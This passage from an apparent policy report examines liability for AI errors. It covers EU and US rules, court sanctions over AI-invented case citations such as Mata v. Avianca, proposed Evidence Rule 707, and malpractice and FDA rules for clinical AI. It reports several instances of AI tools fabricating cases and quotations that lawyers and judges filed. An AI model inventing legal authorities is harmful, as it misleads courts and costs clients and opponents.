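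Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12 to 14, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

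The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so the right in Article 86 formally applies already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

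### What US health record software must disclose

Current US rules require disclosures about the tool in general, whereas the EU requires logs of its operation. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers who supply predictive decision support, including AI, as part of certified health record software must provide "source attributes" for it. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* describes these as information about how a tool was developed, trained and validated, sometimes called a model card.

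Developers have had to comply with the rule since 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The rule affects most of American medicine. Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* reports that certified software supports the care provided by 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals. But the rule doesn't cover a chatbot that a doctor opens in another window.

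A model card could help an investigator find out whether the developer had tested the dosing tool on elderly patients with weak kidneys. The investigator would still need the log to find out which creatinine value the tool used that morning and what the doctor saw.

Even this disclosure may end, because *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5) proposes to remove the model card requirements. ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, published the proposal on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Model cards may still help a hospital choose a tool or investigate an injury, even if doctors get little from them during a visit.

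The proposal would also remove the certification requirement for audit reports (Holland & Knight, 2026). These reports help a hospital see who opened or changed a patient's record. Developers could still offer both features voluntarily, and Drummond Group advises them not to remove existing disclosures while the rule is only a proposal.

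## Duties and sanctions in the courts

In court, a signature usually identifies who accepted a model's advice, because a lawyer or litigant signs almost every document that goes to the judge. A hospital may need a detailed log to find this out. The signer has a legal duty to verify the document, whether she wrote the text, received it from a colleague or generated it with a model.

### What a signature certifies

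In US federal civil cases, the duty to check a filing comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs and files a document certifies, among other things, that after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" they believe its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it (Rule 11(b)(2)). An invented case isn't existing law, so a lawyer who cites one without looking it up can break the rule even if she believed the case was real.

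When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the challenged document. A judge can also act alone by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain herself. The penalty can't exceed what is enough to deter her and others from doing the same. The court can't fine a client for his lawyer's bad legal argument.

Lawyers also have professional duties under the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules, which bind them once a state adopts its own version. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including thoroughness and preparation. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires her to correct one she has already made. A lawyer who files an invented case by accident may therefore breach Rule 1.1 immediately, but Rule 3.3 only if she learns of the error and doesn't correct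 it.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. How much they have to check depends on the tool and the task, but they must review the citations and analysis in any court filing before submitting it. The opinion is advisory, though courts and disciplinary bodies can use it as a guide.

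A corrected brief can still misdescribe the cases it cites. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise a brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

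### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known case, passenger Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. When the airline, Avianca, asked the court to dismiss his claim, one of his lawyers researched the reply with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find several of them, so the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had written, including the fake *Varghese* opinion that Westlaw and Lexis later added to their databases by mistake.

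In June 2023, Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges named on the fake opinions. He accepted that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, but called relying on fake opinions "an abuse of the adversary system". Liu and colleagues found that later courts repeated this phrase. He also wrote that the matter would have looked different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. Courts still treat a lawyer's conduct after a warning as an important part of the offence.

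### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lawyer who teaches in Paris, began listing decisions like this one in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. UNC Law Library counted 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June.

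Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore misses invented citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew in time, or that the judge didn't mention. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI.

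Some entries may not involve AI. An early version of the database lists 50 decisions from 9 to 23 January 2026, and in 44 the use of AI is only "implied". Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes how hard this can be to establish. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer couldn't explain them, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part. The court didn't decide where the citations came from, because the duty to verify them is the same whether or not AI produced them. It removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

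Human error is also more common than the attention to AI suggests. *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT. This doesn't contradict Charlotin's count, since two thousand bad filings would hardly be visible among millions. The researchers also found it very difficult to distinguish hallucinations from human mistakes at that scale, so AI could be adding errors that their method can't separate from the rest.

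### Who files them

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's database to study 114 American cases in which lawyers submitted such filings between June 2023 and October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

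These figures don't show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file an invented case, because small practices make up much of the profession. To compare the risks, a researcher would need to know how many documents each kind of firm files. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, since they have more staff and better access to databases.

The tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those and Westlaw's AI tools in six, so paying for a specialised product didn't always protect users.

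People without lawyers accounted for another 160 American cases in the same data, more than the lawyers did. In June 2026, UNC Law Library similarly found that about 60% of cases involved self-represented litigants.

### From a warning to a dismissed claim

Most decisions don't lead to the large fines that make the news. The table sorts the 50 decisions from January 2026 by the outcome Charlotin recorded. The second column includes one prosecutor.

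| Outcome | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 16 | 4 |
| Order to pay money | 3 | 2 |
| Claim dismissed, or dismissal recommended | 1 | 1 |
| Filing struck out or arguments ignored | 2 | 1 |
| Referral to the bar | 0 | 2 |
| Other penalty or instruction | 0 | 4 |
| Order to show cause | 1 | 3 |
| No sanction recorded | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 22 |

Courts ordered payment in only five of the 50 cases, though some cases with an order to show cause may have ended in a fine later. One self-represented litigant in California had to pay $500. A Florida court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to talk to bar associations or law students about the experience.

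Penalties for lawyers have risen as ignorance has become a weaker excuse. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that a New York judge put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000 in April 2025. By December, a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic". The largest sums come from fee awards, which compensate the other side for the time spent exposing the error. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fake citations.

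Dismissing a case is harsher still, and the client bears most of the loss. A Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim after a lawyer cited an invented case, and a judge in Texas recommended permanently dismissing a self-represented litigant's claim. The client in the Nebraska appeal also lost the arguments that depended on the fictitious cases, although the mistake was his lawyer's. A fine or a referral is a better first response unless the client knew what was happening, because it penalizes the person who failed to check.

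Judges also distinguish between the people who worked on a document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* summarises a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware, who found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based in the area who works with colleagues from elsewhere. The finding against him upholds the rule that every signer answers for the document, but his lighter treatment reflects that he received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

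A reliable-looking source can also affect whether a court imposes sanctions. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a nonexistent case that Bloomberg Law had reported. The court refused to impose sanctions because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith. A lawyer who copies a citation from a chatbot would find it much harder to make that argument now.

### Whether sanctions deter

A fine can deter a lawyer only if the expected penalty is higher than the cost of checking. Let *c* be the cost of checking a brief, *q* the chance that an unchecked brief leads to a fine, and *F* the size of the fine. On money alone, checking is worthwhile when

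*qF* > *c*.

Suppose a lawyer needs three hours, worth $900, to check ten citations from a model that invents about one in 80. The brief has about a 12% chance of containing an invented case. If the court notices and fines half of such briefs, the lawyer has a 6% chance of being fined, and checking saves money only if the fine would exceed $15,000 ($900/0.06). Few fines are that large. Embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of discipline add to the penalty, but none of them will influence a lawyer who doesn't know that models invent cases.

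The number of filings with fabricated citations has recently fallen. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that it was still growing, and quoted judges who had concluded that lighter sanctions weren't working. Robert later reported a decline from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had recorded only 117 for the fourth quarter.

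The last figure will probably rise. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. Bloomberg Government reported a total of only 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

Even if the decline is real, sanctions may not have caused it. Charlotin mainly credits models and tools, which improved during the same months. Judges may also have stopped writing about every invented case now that these are no longer a novelty. The evidence that sanctions deter individual lawyers is weak. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared more than once, and judges criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days, though he may have filed some of those papers before any court had punished him.

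Sanctions also come after the opponent and the judge have done the checking. Liu and colleagues call them reactive and uneven, and argue for automated checking. Sobel and colleagues likewise suggest that legal institutions may need systems to screen citations.

Screening would work best if courts used it to request corrections. If 6% of citations are defective and errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has an 84% chance of containing at least one defective citation (1 − 0.94³⁰). A court that treated every flag as misconduct would accuse most of the profession, often wrongly, since even the best checking agents flag many correct citations. It could instead send the flagged citations back to the filer with a short deadline for correction, and consider sanctions if the filer ignored the request or defended a case that didn't exist.

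Sobel and colleagues also argue that courts shouldn't treat a citation error differently because AI produced it, since the result looks the same as a human error. This is sensible for screening, because the software can't determine where an error came from. The origin may still matter when a judge decides on a penalty, because a page of invented cases, unlike a slip such as a wrong digit in a real citation, suggests that nobody looked anything up.

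### Rules that require confirmation

Some courts now state this duty explicitly. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require verification in filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This wording covers citation errors whether or not AI caused them. It doesn't expressly address whether a real case supports the argument.

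An explicit statement mostly repeats what a signature already implies, but it reminds the filer at the right moment and makes it harder to claim ignorance. Pfefferkorn proposes that every court require lawyers to take training and declare that they understand AI can make mistakes. She expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and then file an unchecked brief anyway. Researchers could measure the effect of Florida's rule by comparing defective citations there before and after the change with those in states that kept their old rules.

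### England after Ayinde

In June 2025, the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the duty also applies when someone else did the research. The court was deciding two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist.

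Penalties range from a public reprimand or a costs order to contempt of court, with referral to the police in the worst cases. The court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them and instead referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also told the leaders of the profession that guidance alone was not enough and that they had to take practical measures.

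The errors continued in 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases with AI problems that year (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

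According to a Guardian report quoted in The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a senior crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary case, which apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". A rule aimed at people who knowingly use a chatbot could easily miss such errors, because search engines now put AI text above the links.

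### Litigants without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, but the ABA's professional duties don't, and a court can't refer them to a bar for discipline. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, so a judge can expect less of someone with no legal training. This probably helps explain why 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants in the January decisions received only a warning.

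Leniency costs the other side money. Suppose Ms Ortega had no lawyer and cited an invented case against her landlord. If the court only warned her, he would still have to pay his lawyer for the hours spent looking for the case. One reasonable compromise is for the court to let her correct the brief first and order costs only if she repeats the mistake.

Liu and colleagues point out that fines and disclosure rules weren't designed for litigants who represent themselves. If penalties keep rising while checking AI output remains expensive, these litigants may stop using AI for their cases or decide that hiring a lawyer is cheaper, but neither option is much help to those who can't afford a lawyer.

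### When the judge makes the mistake

Judges have issued orders with fabricated content too. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors that included made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. Scott Schlegel, a judge who helped write AI guidelines for the judiciary, says that when judges make such mistakes, "it becomes the law".

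Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, so a litigant has to notice the error and request a correction or appeal. Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, also asked about the two federal rulings. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey blamed an intern's use of generative AI and banned the technology in his chambers. A ban is simple, but an invented case can still reach a ruling through a party's brief. Checking every citation in a draft ruling would catch errors from both sources.

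The federal courts have no common approach to AI. In a survey of federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) found that one in three permit AI in their chambers and one in four have no official policy. Most had not been offered training. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the 94 federal districts are "all operating on an ad hoc basis".

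### Proposed Rule 707

Different rules apply when someone offers a model's output as evidence of what happened. Suppose the man who bled after the wrong dose of enoxaparin sues the hospital, and his daughter wants to tell the jury that ChatGPT attributed the bleeding to the dose. If he called a medical expert who relied on a model for that opinion, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require him to show that the expert's methods were reliable. The daughter isn't an expert, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to her. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the starker example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

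Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, redrafted it in May after public comment. The new version covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, if a court would treat the same conclusion from a person as expert testimony. The party would have to give notice and show that the output:

1. will help the judge or jury;
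2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

A party would ordinarily need an expert to meet these conditions, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. In its draft note, the committee also tells judges to consider which records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A party with a complete log would therefore have an advantage over one with only a screenshot.

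Some commenters thought the rule premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters objected to the term "machine-generated" as too broad, and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence". Jeffrey Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally stops a witness from repeating an out-of-court statement as proof that it is true. The committee doubts that this rule applies, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a model.

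Rule 707 is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafters, declined to act on it in June 2026 and returned it for further study. The drafters scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. If they revive it, the new text will need another round of public comment. For now, a judge who wants to keep the daughter's account of ChatGPT's answer from the jury has to use general rules, such as the one that excludes evidence more likely to mislead than to help.

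## Liability and regulation in medicine

The man who bled after receiving twice the recommended dose of enoxaparin still has to show that someone is legally responsible, whatever a judge decides about the daughter's testimony. He could sue the doctor who accepted the dose, the hospital that installed the software or the company that developed it. To win a malpractice claim against the doctor, he would usually have to prove negligence.

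### What the patient has to prove

Malpractice claims have the same basic elements in the United States and Germany, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the patient's injury.

A doctor breaches her duty to a patient when she fails to meet the standard of care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, explain that US law traditionally requires a doctor to use the skill and knowledge that physicians normally have. Some states now use the standard of what a reasonable physician would have done. Under either standard, a bad outcome doesn't prove negligence, and each side usually calls medical experts to describe good practice.

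The man's expert could argue that a careful doctor would have opened the laboratory results before prescribing for an 80-year-old, because kidney function can change within days and a calculated clearance of 33 was close to the limit of 30. The doctor's expert could reply that the screen showed a creatinine value and a green tick, and that most of her colleagues would have accepted the dose.

Causation is a separate problem, because patients sometimes bleed on the correct dose too. Let *r*₀ be the risk of a serious bleed on the correct dose and *r*₁ the risk on the higher one. If the extra drug only adds bleeds and never prevents any, the chance that the overdose caused this one is

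1 − *r*₀/*r*₁.

A US court usually requires the patient to show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. If the breach was an overdose, it must therefore have more than doubled the risk of that injury. If the overdose raised the risk from 2% to 5%, the chance that it caused the injury is 60%, and the patient could win. If it raised the risk only to 3%, the chance is 33%, and the patient would probably lose, even if everyone agreed that the dose was wrong.

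### The doctor, the hospital and the developer

The man can use the log of the morning's events to argue against each of them, but each can argue in defence that someone else is responsible.

| Possible defendant | The man's argument | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | She accepted the dose in 18 seconds without looking at the latest creatinine | The screen gave no date, and the software had approved the dose |
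| Hospital | It never tested whether the tool used the newest results in its charts | It relied on the developer's testing and the doctor's review |
| Developer | Its software used an old result and didn't show how old it was | The doctor made the final decision |

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs and for its own mistakes in choosing, installing and monitoring software. An injured patient could also bring a product liability claim against the developer for a faulty design or an inadequate warning. But US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and a company that supplies doctors can often meet its duty to warn by warning them instead of their patients.

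*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But that is one state's decision, and Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

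The cause of an error can also be harder to find than it was in this case. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that it is difficult to establish what caused an error when nobody can see how a system reached its result. The man has the log, but for a patient without one, the doctor would probably be the easiest person to sue.

### Who should be responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards (2024) holds the physician ultimately responsible. It treats AI as a tool, like others that physicians use for diagnosis and treatment, and expects physicians who choose to use it to respond appropriately to its advice. State boards discipline physicians but don't compensate patients, so this position describes a professional duty, not a rule for dividing damages. That duty makes sense, because a physician who could blame the software would have less reason to check its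 advice.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, wants responsibility for harm from clinical AI to depend on how much control each party has. Its October framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also says that fear of liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI.

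In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the policy would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, and would make an organisation that requires physicians to use a particular product responsible for harmful errors that result. In one of the AMA's examples, which closely resembles the bleed, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to verify the inputs.

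The argument from control is persuasive in that case. If the hospital's doctors prescribe the drug 10,000 times a year and spend 30 seconds each time confirming the date of the creatinine, the checks take about 83 hours a year, and doctors will still sometimes forget them. The developer could make a single change that displays the date every time. Making the developer pay for the injury gives it a reason to do so.

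The words "as intended" are harder to apply. Suppose the developer instructs doctors to confirm every laboratory value. The doctor who took 18 seconds didn't do this, so she would lose her protection, and any developer could add such an instruction to its product. But if a court ignored the instruction because nobody has time to follow it, a doctor could be protected after approving advice she hadn't read. A law would therefore need to specify how much checking doctors must do.

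The AMA framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which a hospital or practice agrees to reimburse the developer for damages the developer has to pay. The patient may receive the same amount, but the developer has less reason to fix the product. A licence agreement like the one in Alabama can be worse for the patient, because it may defeat his claim against the developer. If the state also protected physicians who used AI as intended, he could lose against both the developer and the physician.

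Hospitals share some of the AMA's concerns. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, since hospitals can't easily find flaws in a system whose workings they can't see. An AMA resolution quotes a similar request from the American Hospital Association for standards that apply to developers after a tool is finished. These requests don't answer the claim that a hospital should pay when it makes a tool compulsory. The hospital is also better placed than the developer to notice that the tool misreads the hospital's charts.

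AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants regulators to keep their current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This is a reasonable objection to monitoring a scheduling tool as closely as a dosing tool. It is a weak objection to monitoring the dosing tool, because that tool's fault appeared only when it was connected to a hospital's charts.

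### When the AI found what the doctor missed

Liability also depends on what jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest, then decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The table shows some of the results for the brain bleed.

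| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a stated share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the last figure, and a similar 78.7% for the chest scan when the AI had found the cancer.

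The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with having no AI, the share of participants who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points when the AI contradicted the radiologist. It fell by about six points when the AI supported the radiologist, though that drop could be chance in groups of this size. The AI may therefore add more to a radiologist's legal risk when it disagrees than it removes when it agrees.

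Jurors have some reason to consider the AI's finding, since it suggests that the bleed was visible. But they see a biased sample of its flags. Suppose an AI with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed. It flags 18 of the scans with a bleed and 49 of the 980 without one, so 73% of its flags are false alarms. A lawsuit over a missed bleed that the AI flagged can only come from the 18 correct flags. Jurors who don't know about the 49 false alarms will probably think that ignoring a flag is more careless than it is.

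Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it, and Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right. But a radiologist can't count on a court hearing about these errors, and may order a follow-up test for every case the AI flags to be safe. In the example, 49 healthy patients would then have a test they didn't need. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine".

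Bernstein's group also ran an experiment with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, to study whether a radiologist's way of working affects liability. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice with AI than when the radiologist had read it only once, even though the radiologist still missed the bleed. A careful process can therefore protect a doctor even when it doesn't prevent the mistake, provided she can prove that she followed it.

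These percentages don't transfer directly to treatment advice, because reading an image is a recognition task. But people would probably still ask why the doctor ignored a warning.

### Following or rejecting treatment advice

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose ovarian cancer patient had been harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

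Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with adults in the United States and Germany and with German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint, whereas US jurors choose between experts hired by each side. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
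|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious slip.)

Among US adults in 2020, the AI's agreement raised the physician's rating by 1.2 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.7 points. The AI's recommendation therefore affected ratings more than following standard practice did, even when the AI recommended five times the usual dose. By 2023 the two effects had shrunk to 0.4 and 0.3 points. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held, but the AI's influence had fallen by about two-thirds. This could reflect a change in public opinion or a different pool of survey participants.

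Physicians are most exposed to liability when they depart from both the AI's advice and standard care. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants in the later study rated following and rejecting the advice about equally, though the researchers' test allowed for a gap of half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points. The researchers conclude from these results that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI, a more reassuring view than the AMA's.

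A court's verdict could differ from these ratings of reasonableness, which all come from one written case without lawyers or testimony. The 248 German physicians came from four academic hospitals and may have less experience of malpractice cases than court-appointed experts. Tacconelli and colleagues also point out that liability risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed, which their experiment can't measure. Following bad advice offers little legal protection if it makes an injury much more likely.

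### Blame in both directions

In the earlier example, the AI recommends an ACE inhibitor for a man with high blood pressure whose old discharge letter mentions angioedema. The drug is standard care for most patients like him. If the doctor follows the advice and his airway swells, his lawyer will ask why she didn't read the letter. But if she remembers the letter and prescribes something else, and he later has a stroke, his lawyer will ask why she rejected advice that agreed with the guideline.

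She has a good answer to the second question only if she can prove the letter was her reason. The Federation of State Medical Boards advises doctors to be ready to explain why they followed an AI's advice and to document why they departed from it. A note such as "ACE inhibitor not suitable: angioedema in an old discharge letter" takes a few seconds and would help her expert show that the decision was reasonable.

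People tend to blame operators because they seem to be in control, according to Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim, and physicians are consistently seen as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. A doctor who expects blame whether she follows the AI or overrides it may prefer to be wrong by following it. She would then have a legal motive to defer to the AI, in addition to automation bias.

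Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care could also come to include AI. If most doctors check doses with a model, a patient could argue that a doctor who didn't was negligent. Tobia and colleagues expect that any legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as AI becomes more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual.

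### When US law treats software as a medical device

Liability law acts after an injury, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before a product reaches patients. Its authority depends on whether the software is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support from that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

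1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns, such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

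Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting all four criteria is exempt from regulation as a device. The tools in the radiology experiments fail the first criterion because they analyse scans. A program that gives advice directly to patients fails the third. A language model that reads a chart and recommends a drug to a doctor can meet the first three, so whether it is exempt often depends on the fourth.

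The guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, widened the exclusion. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The agency now will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. This suits a dosing tool, because any alternatives it listed would be wrong doses. It is less suitable for the patient with the lung nodule, because several plans may be defensible and a single recommendation would hide the others.

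Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth criterion instead of the third, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the reasoning behind the software's recommendation. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". It will also consider how automated the software is, according to National Law Review.

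The revision doesn't specifically address language models. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, although the document never mentions AI. They also consider it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without first asking for public comment.

### Is the chance to review enough?

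According to Frier Levitt's summary, the FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion describe the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and how they developed and validated the algorithm. National Law Review adds that the output should include enough information about the patient for a clinician to review the recommendation. On that reading, the dosing tool may not meet the criterion, because its screen didn't show the date of the creatinine result.

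Adding the date would make review possible, but the criterion concerns whether the software is meant to enable review, not how often doctors detect its errors. In the CORA study, physicians could read every cited passage, yet when the system's answer was wrong, only a third of their final decisions were right. A developer's product could therefore pass a legal test based on the opportunity to review even if most reviewers miss its errors.

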